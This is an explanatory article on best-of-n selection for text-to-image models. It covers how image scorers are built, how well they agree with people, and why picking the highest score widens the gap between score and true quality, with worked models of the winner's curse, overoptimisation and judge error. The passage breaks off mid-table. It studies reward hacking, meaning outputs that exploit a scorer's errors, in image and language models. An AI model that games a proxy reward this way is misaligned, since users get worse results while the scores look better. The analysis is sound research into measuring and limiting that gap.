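# Reward hacking in best-of-n image generation: how learned scorers shape which images are kept

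## What is best-of-n selection, and what do image scorers measure?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Each run starts from different random noise, so two runs on the same prompt give different pictures, and one is often clearly better. Best-of-n selection uses this variation. The generator draws n pictures for one prompt (the candidates), a second model scores each one, and the user receives only the picture with the highest score. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require retraining the generator.

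The second model, the scorer, takes the place of a person who would otherwise look through all the candidates. The images the user gets therefore depend on what the scorer learned to measure, and commonly used scorers learned to measure rather different things.

### From noise to image

Most generators in this field are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real pictures, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to erase the picture, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise given the prompt, removes some of it, and repeats. Each repetition is one denoising step. A flow-matching network instead predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which the noisy image should change to become a clean one, and a numerical solver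 follows that velocity in small steps. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, ran two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, for 64 steps per image, and a flow-matching model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, for 32. The steps usually operate on a compressed code for the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

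The starting noise, or seed, strongly affects the image. Many samplers are deterministic and add no randomness after the seed, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, describe a fixed mapping from noise to image and build on earlier findings that some noises lead to better images than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used Stable Diffusion v2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 550 prompts. Many of the prompts were awkward requests, such as a deer together with a truck. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and only 42% of the images passed. Choosing among several images gives better odds of a match than taking the first one, provided the person choosing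 can tell which images are right.

Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise alone doesn't determine the image, and two copies of the same unfinished image can turn out differently.

It is possible to estimate the finished image well before the last step. For a flow-matching model the estimate, or preview, is

x̂₀ = xₜ − σₜ · v

where xₜ is the current noisy image, σₜ the current noise level and v the velocity that the network has just predicted. The formula is easiest to follow in the common straight-line version of the method. There the noisy image is a mixture, (1 − σ) parts clean image and σ parts noise, and the true velocity is the noise minus the clean image. Subtracting σ times that velocity cancels the noise and leaves the clean image. A diffusion sampler gets its preview by removing all of the predicted noise at once, and the result approximates the average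 of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. That average is why early previews look blurred: while the noise is strong, many different pictures remain possible, and the preview blends them. Previews need no extra run of the generator, as Guimarães and Perona point out, because the sampler computes these quantities anyway.

### Best-of-n and its cost

Best-of-n selection draws n seeds, runs the sampler to the end on each, scores every finished image against the prompt, and delivers the one with the highest score. In symbols, the delivered image is the xᵢ that maximises r(xᵢ, c), where c is the prompt and r is the scorer.

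Compute grows in proportion to n. If one image needs T denoising steps, n candidates need n × T, and best-of-n discards all but one of the finished images. Dividing the total by T gives the compute multiplier, which for plain best-of-n is n. For example, four candidates from Stable Diffusion XL at 64 steps each take 256 steps, a multiplier of 4. In research, Ma, Tong and colleagues used 2,880 network evaluations per prompt at 30 per image, or 96 candidates, and Kim and colleagues used up to 256 candidates. Commercial services typically return no more than about four images per prompt, according to Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*.

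Counting denoising steps leaves out the scorer's running time. This hardly matters with a 64-step generator and a small scorer, but it matters a lot with newer generators that need only one step. Bucciarelli and colleagues timed best-of-four selection with a single-step generator and a standard vision-language scorer at 1,108 milliseconds. Using a scorer that worked directly on the generator's internal features, without decoding them to pixels, reduced the total to 565 milliseconds.

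### How the scorers are built

*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the oldest of the common scorers, which was designed to grade captions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP converts a picture and a text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, that point in similar directions when the picture and text match. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for CLIPScore as 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, with negative values set to zero. A cosine of 0.30 therefore gives a score of 0.75. In image generation, the score is used to compare different pictures against the same text.

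The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features, trained on people's ratings of how images look. It does not take the prompt as input, as *ReNO* (2024) stresses, so a picture of a castle gets the same score whether the user asked for a castle or a bicycle.

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 all learned from human choices between images. Each training example is a prompt with two images, one of which somebody preferred. Write a for the score of the preferred image and b for the score of the other. The scores imply a probability that a person prefers the first image:

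P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The standard training method adjusts the scorer to minimize the loss, −ln P. Suppose the preferred image scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. Then P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the preferred image's score and lowers the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score of 1.5 therefore means little by itself, but *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) observes that people routinely apply scorers trained on pairs to single images. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it only compares images made for the same prompt.

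A more recent approach needs no preference data. It involves showing the image to a general vision-language model and asking a yes/no question. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. VQAScore, another scorer common in this literature, works the same way.

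| Scorer | Built on | Learned from | Part of quality it can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 400 million web images with captions | Mainly match to the prompt |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP image features | Ratings of looks | Looks only |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a model similar in purpose to CLIP | About 137,000 expert comparisons | Both, leaning towards match |
| PickScore | CLIP | Over 500,000 choices by users of a public website | Both, in one number |
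| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices by annotators | Both, in one number |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Both, in one number |
| Yes/no question | Any vision-language model | General training on images and text | Mainly match, depending on the question |

The criteria given to annotators explain some of the last column. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward's annotators rated each image on match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, which tilts the score towards match compared with PickScore. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) told annotators to weigh aesthetics, match and overall coherence together. They also put more effort into clean labels than their predecessors did. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the data, and they trained only on pairs with very high agreement. HPSv3 also outputs a range for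 each score instead of a single number, to reduce the effect of wrong or contested labels.

### How often the scorers agree with people

The usual test takes pairs of images that people have already compared and counts how often the scorer scores the preferred image higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first four columns below come from Ma, Shui and colleagues, and the last two come from newer tests in *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

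| Agreement with human choices (%) | HPDv3 (HPSv3's data) | HPDv2 (HPSv2's data) | Pick-a-Pic (PickScore's data) | ImageReward test set | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 | – | – |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | – | – |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | – | – |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 57.6 | 70.0 |
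| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 55.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 60.2 | 70.9 |

These accuracies are modest, and scorers do better on data like their own training data. PickScore reaches 70.5% on data from the same source as its training set but only 57.6% on MMRB2, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models do better on MMRB2 but still fall well short of full agreement with the labels. The best scorer that Kan and colleagues trained reached 72.0%, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74.4%. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels themselves. When three experts relabelled GenAI-Bench and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label, HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%.

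As the table shows, the aesthetic predictor correctly predicted 76.8% of people's choices on HPDv2, more than ImageReward did, even though it had no access to the prompt. So, at least on that dataset, much of a scorer's apparent skill at judging images for a prompt can come from judging their looks alone.

It is useful to separate two parts of image quality, how well an image matches its prompt and how good it looks. Preference data mix them, because two images for one prompt usually differ in both. Su and colleagues isolated prompt match by giving scorers one image with a correct and an incorrect caption and checking whether they rated the correct one higher. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model scored through a yes/no question, was right 89.4% of the time, but it predicted only 56.6% of human choices on the ImageReward test set. HPSv3 did worse on captions, at 76.5%, but better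 on human choices, at 66.8%. PickScore got 63.8% on captions.

Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences makes a model worse at recognizing what is in a picture. Their comparison is slightly flawed because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, while the HPSv3 paper lists the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. But they found the same decline in a smaller model that they trained on preferences themselves. More preference data may not fix the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference scorer trained on about 5 million votes, and its developers still added separate checks for whether the image contained what the prompt requested.

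The choice of scorer determines which aspect of image quality improves. When Ma, Tong and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor to select images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIPScore instead raised CLIPScore to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68.

Agreement rates may overstate how well a scorer ranks best-of-n candidates. Test pairs often compare images from different generators, whereas best-of-n candidates all come from one generator, so they are probably closer in quality and harder to rank. Kim and colleagues' benchmark is more like best-of-n because it compares images from a single generator for the same prompt, but it only tests whether images match the prompt. On its general prompts, ImageReward scored an image that people judged a match above one they judged a mismatch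 about 76% of the time, compared with about 75% for PickScore and 67% for CLIP.

### GenEval

Much of the evidence on best-of-n uses *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), an automatic benchmark that tests whether images match their prompts. It has 553 prompts, written from templates such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", in six tasks: a single object, two objects, counting (two to four of something), colour, relative position, and two objects each with its own colour. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and simple rules check their number and position. For colour, the program crops out each object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. The overall score is the pass rate averaged over the six tasks, so a score of 0.60 means that roughly 60% of images were correct.

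GenEval ignores how attractive an image is, so an ugly image passes a prompt for four stop signs if it shows four recognisable ones. Within this narrow scope, GenEval initially did well, agreeing with human annotators on 83% of images, compared with 88% agreement between two annotators. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned for each task, reached 80%. Ghosh and colleagues list cases where GenEval's checks fail, including overlapping objects of the same kind, objects with holes, and clip art.

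GenEval now has little room to measure improvement, since *RAISE* (2026) reports a score of 0.94. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. That audit relied on another model's judgment, and because it covered only failures, it doesn't show how many images GenEval passes wrongly. Still, it makes small differences near the top of the scale hard to trust. Older generators such as Stable Diffusion v1.5 are far below that range, scoring around 0.43 without selection.

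### When the score and the quality part ways

A scorer's number is a proxy reward. The system maximises it because true quality, which is what people care about, is impractical to measure for every candidate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the proxy reward and true quality the proxy gap. True quality is usually estimated by asking people, and it matters whether they judged how well the image matches the prompt, how good it looks, or both.

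The gap between score and quality has a mild form, overstatement, and a severe form, overoptimisation. Suppose score and quality share one scale, and going from one candidate to 16 raises the score by 1.0 and quality by 0.6. The user gets a better image, but the score overstates the improvement. If going from one candidate to 64 instead raises the score by 1.3 and quality by only 0.5, then quality fell between 16 and 64 candidates while the score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, or reward hacking in the strict sense that the survey uses. Many papers use these terms more loosely. Ma, Tong and colleagues, for instance, use "verifier hacking" for selection that drifts towards a scorer's bias, even where an independent grader still rates the selected images higher overall.

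*ImageReward* (2023) gives an example of a scorer overstating how much selection improves images. The study selected the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, once with PickScore and once with ImageReward. People then compared the selected images with unselected ones, giving a single overall preference rather than judging prompt match and appearance separately. Selection with PickScore raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.70, and people preferred the selected image 72.2% of the time. Selection with ImageReward raised its own score to 1.34, about twice the gain, but people preferred the selected image only slightly more often, 73.3% of the time. Some of the extra score may reflect real improvement, because a win rate measures how often an image is better, not by how much.

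Best-of-n selection does not change the generator, so it can return only images that the generator already produces. An image that the scorer badly overrates can win only if it is among the n candidates. Fine-tuning on the same score changes the generator and can push it towards images that it would almost never have produced before.

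## Why does choosing the highest score widen the gap between score and quality?

A candidate can win because it is a good image, because the scorer overrates it, or both. On average, the winner's score is therefore higher than its quality, even if the scorer's errors cancel out across all the candidates. As n grows, the winning score rises, and so does the part of it that comes from error.

Economists call this the winner's curse. The highest bid in an auction tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes best-of-n as the same situation, with scores in place of bids. The winner's curse alone only means that the top score tends to overstate the image's quality. Overoptimisation also requires the images with the very highest scores to be worse, on average, than images with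 somewhat lower scores.

### When errors are normal

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0. Quality has variance 1 and error has variance s². A quality of 0 is then the generator's average for the prompt, and one unit is one standard deviation of quality.

The error here varies from one image to another, even though a scorer usually gives the same image the same score every time. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives an equivalent formula for the overstatement and stresses that it needs the variance of the scorer's whole error, including its consistent bias toward certain kinds of image. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

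Let m_n be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal numbers. It is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.83 for n = 256. Scores have variance 1 + s², so the winner's expected score is

√(1 + s²) · m_n

Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores. With normal variables, the expected quality of a candidate that scores x is x/(1 + s²). Putting in the winner's expected score gives

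expected quality of the winner = m_n / √(1 + s²)

and subtracting this from the score gives

expected overstatement = s² · m_n / √(1 + s²)

When s = 1, quality and overstatement each make up half of the winner's score. Each is 0.73 with 4 candidates, 1.25 with 16 and 2.00 with 256. With a perfect scorer, the winner's quality would be 1.03, 1.77 and 2.83.

With s = 1, this scorer puts two random candidates in the right order 75% of the time, about as often as ImageReward scored a matching image above a mismatched one in the test by Kim and colleagues, so it is not a particularly bad scorer. A scorer that is right only 60% of the time has an s of about 3.1. When it chooses from 16 candidates, the chosen image has a quality of 0.55 and a score 5.2 higher than that.

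Since m_n always grows with n, expected quality never falls in this model, but it rises slowly. Going from 16 to 256 candidates takes 16 times the compute and adds 0.75 to expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and infer that a fall in quality must have some other cause.

Dividing every score by 1 + s² would remove the overstatement but leave the same winner.

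*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this model. Language models rewrote their own instructions, and the best of four rewrites was chosen on a small set of questions, then measured again on other questions. The normal model predicted what fraction of the winner's apparent advantage would remain on the new questions, with an average error of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions were less accurate where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. The errors in the rewrites' scores came from sampling a limited number of questions, and averages over questions tend to be close to normal, but there is no such reason to expect normal errors from an image scorer.

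### Rare images that fool the scorer

In a modified version of this example, each candidate has probability p = 0.01 of being an image that the scorer badly overrates. Such an image outscores every ordinary candidate, but its quality is −2, worse than about 98% of ordinary images. The other candidates are the same as before, with s = 1. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real scorer.

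A single such image is enough to win. The chance that n candidates include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of delivering one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Expected quality is

(1 − p)ⁿ · m_n/√2 − 2 · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Candidates | Quality with normal errors only | Chance of delivering a fooling image | Quality with fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 8% | 0.77 |
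| 11 | 1.12 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.08 |
| 128 | 1.83 | 72% | −0.94 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 92% | −1.69 |

Quality peaks at 11 candidates, but the score keeps rising as more are added, a pattern called overoptimisation. Beyond about 60 candidates, the user would do better to take a single image with no selection.

The turning point depends on how common the fooling images are. If they make up one in a thousand, it moves to roughly 70 candidates. Even if the fooling images were average, with a quality of 0, instead of terrible, quality would peak at about 23 candidates and fall to 0.15 at 256.

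A standard accuracy test could miss this. Adding the fooling images lowers the scorer's accuracy on random pairs only from 75% to 73.6%, because few pairs contain one. Best-of-n is much more sensitive to them because it picks the image with the highest score.

The example also assumes the same p for every prompt. If instead fooling images exist for only one prompt in ten, and make up 10% of the images for those prompts, the overall rate is still 1%. Average quality across all prompts now keeps rising, from 0.98 with 16 candidates to 1.60 with 256, even though at 256 practically every vulnerable prompt gets a fooling image. A rising average therefore doesn't rule out overoptimisation on some prompts.

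Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves for quality as n grows: it rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls steadily. They state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but this is not true of every such measure. Suppose images are good (quality 1) if their scores are in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.999th percentiles, and bad (quality 0) otherwise. Expected quality is then 0.51 with one candidate, 0.10 with ten, 0.99 with a thousand and almost 0 with a million. The claim does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in the example with fooling images. In general, though, quality that falls at one value of n may rise again at a larger one.

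### How far selection moves the output

Papers on best-of-n often plot quality against a quantity other than n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It measures how much the distribution of delivered outputs differs from the generator's own distribution, and it lets researchers compare selection with fine-tuning. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. To see where it comes from, replace each image's score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The percentiles of ordinary images spread evenly, with density 1. The largest of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average, over delivered images, of the logarithm of the ratio between these densities, or log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u for delivered images is −1/n, which gives the formula. Its value is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256.

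The derivation assumes that ties never happen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, which choose among a finite set of outputs, although many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true divergence if n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, because repeats are then unlikely. For a generator with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

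Images easily meet the no-repeat condition because the starting noise is continuous, so two seeds almost never give the same picture. Beirami and colleagues also cite later work that extends the upper bound to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models. The scorer can still produce ties. If it only outputs pass or fail, and the system picks at random among the images that pass, the divergence cannot exceed −log(pass rate). At the 42% pass rate that Kim and colleagues found, the limit is 0.87 for any n.

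The formula for the divergence depends only on n, so it doesn't measure quality. Take three scorers: a perfect one, one that scores images at random, and one that ranks them backwards. With 16 candidates, the divergence is 1.84 for all three, but the expected quality is 1.77, 0 and −1.77 respectively. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, if quality is normally distributed, the divergence limits the gain to √(2·KL) standard deviations. For 16 candidates the limit is 1.92, slightly above the perfect scorer's 1.77.

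The rate at which the selected image outscores a fresh one is equally uninformative. A fresh image outscores the selected one only if it is the best of n + 1, so the selected image wins with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% for 16 candidates. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is the upper limit when ties are possible. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that a win rate this high can accompany a large loss of true quality, because the same scorer is used to select the image and to judge it.

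### The rise and fall in language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the full curve carefully. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they ran best-of-n with the small scorers on text from a GPT-3-type model and graded the winners with the large one. Writing d for √KL, they fitted

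quality gain = d · (α − β·d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. They chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower initial rise in quality than in score to ordinary noise, as in the normal model. They attribute β mostly to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger scorers had a smaller β.

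This curve falls much more slowly than the one in the example. If a curve of this form peaks at 11 candidates, the gain disappears at about 1,050 candidates, compared with about 60 in the table above. This is probably because real scorers have many kinds of error with different sizes and frequencies, so the damage builds up gradually.

Quality also falls when it is measured by whether an answer is correct, which avoids the obvious weakness of using a model in place of humans. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) selected from a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute these drops to unusual answers that score well for superficial reasons.

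Training the scorer on more data raises peak quality, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best quality reached at any n grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If image scorers behaved the same way, going from ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons to HPSv3's 1.17 million would raise √(log M) by only 9%. This extrapolation is loose because the experiment's comparisons all came from one generator and one artificial judge, and image datasets differ in both.

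The constants α and β do not transfer to images either. Gao and colleagues also studied divergences up to about 10, and much of that range is beyond current practice with images. Choosing from 4 candidates gives a divergence of 0.64, and choosing from 96 gives 3.57.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Stock returns are a standard example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) kept the assumption that the score is quality plus an independent error, but gave the error a heavy tail. They computed the expected quality of outputs that score above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as increasing n in best-of-n.

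If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the selected score rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality returns to the generator's average, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error rather than from a fairly large error combined with high quality. An extreme score therefore gives almost no information about quality.

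So quality can rise and then fall even when error and quality are unrelated, but in the limit it falls only to the average of unselected images. In the example with fooling images, quality ends far below average because the large errors go to the bad images.

Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that quality keeps rising with the score if the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the scorer makes errors (with variance 4) only on images of middling quality, between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet images that score 2 have an average quality of about 0.9, and images that score 5 average only about 0.3. Hardly any image has a quality of 5, so nearly all images that score 5 are middling ones with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 at extreme scores. The limit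 is actually 1, the top of the middling range, but their point stands, because average quality would grow without bound if errors of the same shape were independent of quality.

They examined two open reward models for text and found that the scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a language model. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. This remains a guess because they could observe only the scores, not the errors.

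Limiting an image scorer's range does not by itself prevent best-of-n from widening the gap between score and quality. A yes/no scorer outputs a probability between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. But best-of-n uses only the ranking, so squeezing a heavy-tailed score into that range with a strictly increasing function leaves the same winner. Bounded scores can help in fine-tuning, where the system weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

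### Average error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume nothing about the shape of the scorer's errors. They require only that the candidates are independent and that score and quality both lie between 0 and some maximum, here taken to be 1. They describe the scorer by a single number, ε, its root mean squared error over the generator's own outputs. They then bound the regret, which is how far the expected quality of best-of-n falls below that of a better way of generating, called the comparator.

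The bound also depends on coverage, or how readily the generator produces what the comparator would. Take prompt match as pass or fail, and let the comparator be the same generator restricted to images that pass. The coverage coefficient C is then 1 divided by the pass rate. It is 2.4 if 42% of images pass and 50 if only 2% do. Leaving out constant factors, regret is at most

C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε

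The first term is the quality lost by drawing too few candidates to include a good one, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the quality lost because choosing the highest score favors images the scorer overrates. Best-of-n returns any given image at most n times as often as the generator alone. The scorer's mean squared error on the returned images is therefore at most n·ε², and its average error is at most √n · ε.

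Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n does lose this much in some cases, up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the scorer overrates outputs that the generator rarely produces, much like the fooling images above. If 1% of images get full marks but deserve zero, ε is 0.1. With 100 candidates, √n · ε reaches 1, the largest possible loss. Small independent errors on every image could give the same ε but would cause a much smaller loss, and an average error, like an average accuracy, doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

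These results describe the worst case for a given ε, and a particular scorer may do better. The experiments, which also tested a more cautious selection rule, used language models.

### Do the assumptions hold for images?

The mathematical parts of this work apply to images as well as text. Separate seeds give independent candidates, as all the calculations require, and a pass/fail judgment of prompt match is bounded, as Huang and colleagues require. If only 2% of the images generated for a prompt match it, a set of 16 candidates will contain no match 72% of the time. Hard prompts, where coverage is low, therefore need many candidates, but each extra candidate is another chance for a badly overrated image to turn up.

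The normality assumption is harder to defend. It may be a fair approximation for how attractive images are, but a pass/fail measure of whether an image matches its prompt isn't normally distributed. Under that measure, expected quality levels off once nearly every selected image passes.

A scorer's error is probably also not independent of quality, partly because scorers reward attractive images as well as images that match the prompt. If true quality means only matching the prompt, the extra score for attractiveness is error, and its size depends on what is in the picture. Whether this leads to overoptimisation depends on how many of the highest-scoring images are attractive but match the prompt poorly.

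ε is also uncertain in practice. Huang and colleagues define it over the outputs of the generator in use, while image scorers usually learn from pictures by many generators, often older ones.

The most important factor is how often a generator produces images that its scorer badly overrates, which is hard to estimate from small samples. If such images make up 1% of the output for a prompt, a sample of 50 will contain none 61% of the time. A service that draws four images per request would deliver an overrated image on about 4% of requests, but with 96 candidates that would rise to 62%.

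## How can quality be measured once a scorer has chosen the image?

Selection inflates the winner's score, so measuring quality requires a judge that wasn't used to choose the image. Many papers use a second model as this judge instead of people. That model may judge ordinary images well and still be unreliable on the images that a scorer picks.

### Why selected images are harder to judge

Suppose all 16 candidates for a prompt are wrong. Of the generator's wrong images, 90% have an obvious fault, such as a missing object, and 10% have a subtle one, such as a cup in front of a plate instead of beside it. The scorer and the judge both catch the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. The judge therefore passes 10% of wrong images chosen at random. But the scorer picks an image with a subtle fault whenever the 16 candidates include one, which happens 81% of the time, and the judge then passes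 it. The judge's error rate is higher on the selected images because the scorer has filtered out the faults that the judge can detect.

The same thing happens when quality is a matter of degree. In the normal model of the previous section, with s = 1, the best of 16 candidates has an average quality of 1.25 and an average score of 2.50, so the scorer's error on it averages 1.25. Now add a judge whose errors are as large as the scorer's and have a correlation of ρ with them. The judge's average rating of the winner is

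1.25 · (1 + ρ)

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the scorer's (ρ = 0), its rating of the winner is right on average. If ρ = 0.5, it rates the winner at 1.88, and if ρ = 1, it gives the same 2.50 as the scorer. On random pairs of images, this judge picks the better one 75% of the time whatever ρ is, so the usual accuracy test can't detect correlated errors.

### A comparison judged by people and by models

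Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured how much automatic judges err on selected images. The study compared best-of-16 selection from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single image from a version of the same model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. This training rewarded images that passed GenEval's automatic checks, which made the model more likely to generate such images. The study and its human labels covered only whether an image matches its prompt, not how good it looks.

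The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates, but none of them appeared in the fine-tuned model's training. Of these, 258 describe harder combinations of objects that GenEval's detector can recognize, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 include objects that it can't recognize, such as a crown or a pretzel.

The scorer was a yes/no question to the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B. Two other models served as judges:

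- The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position.
- The detector judge located objects with a detector called OWLv2, then applied GenEval's rules, including its CLIP-based colour check.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the main comparison in writing: an image would count as correct only if both judges passed it.

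Each model generated 32 images per prompt. Drawing one random set of 16 would add noise, so Bhatnagar averaged over every possible set. With the 32 images ranked by score, best-of-16 delivers the image at rank j with probability

C(32 − j, 15) / C(32, 16)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The image at rank j wins if the set includes it and none of the images ranked above it. The probability is 50% for the top image, 26% for the next and 13% for the third. So 89% of the result depends on how the judge treats the three highest-scoring images out of 32, and its accuracy on the rest hardly matters.

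When both judges had to pass an image, best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts and the fine-tuned model for 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). With the detector judge alone, best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind, but with the vision-language judge alone, it was 2.0 points ahead.

Bhatnagar therefore used human judgements. For every prompt, one labeller judged the scorer's choice from a random set of 16 and one random image from the fine-tuned model. The labeller saw the images in random order, without knowing which model had made them, and marked statements such as "the laptop is left of the pizza" as true or false. An image counted as correct only if every statement was marked true. The table gives the verdicts on these 796 images, with differences calculated from unrounded figures.

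| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct (%) | Fine-tuned model correct (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5 | 70.4 | −10.8 |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0 | 68.1 | −10.1 |

People did find selection behind, but by about half as much as the detector judge did. The vision-language judge found practically no difference.

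The human result has a 95% interval of −10.3 to −0.8 and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Bhatnagar also planned this check only after seeing the judges disagree. A second check, planned before anyone drew its images, is stronger evidence. Its human result put selection 6.5 points behind the fine-tuned model (2.0 to 11.1), while the detector judge put selection 10.3 points behind and the vision-language judge put it 3.5 points ahead. Averaged over both checks, the detector judge overstated the fine-tuned model's lead by 4.5 points, and the vision-language judge understated it by 8.0.

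### Where the judges go wrong

The human labels show how often each judge passed correct and wrong images in the first check.

| Share of images passed (%) | Correct, selected | Correct, fine-tuned | Wrong, selected | Wrong, fine-tuned |
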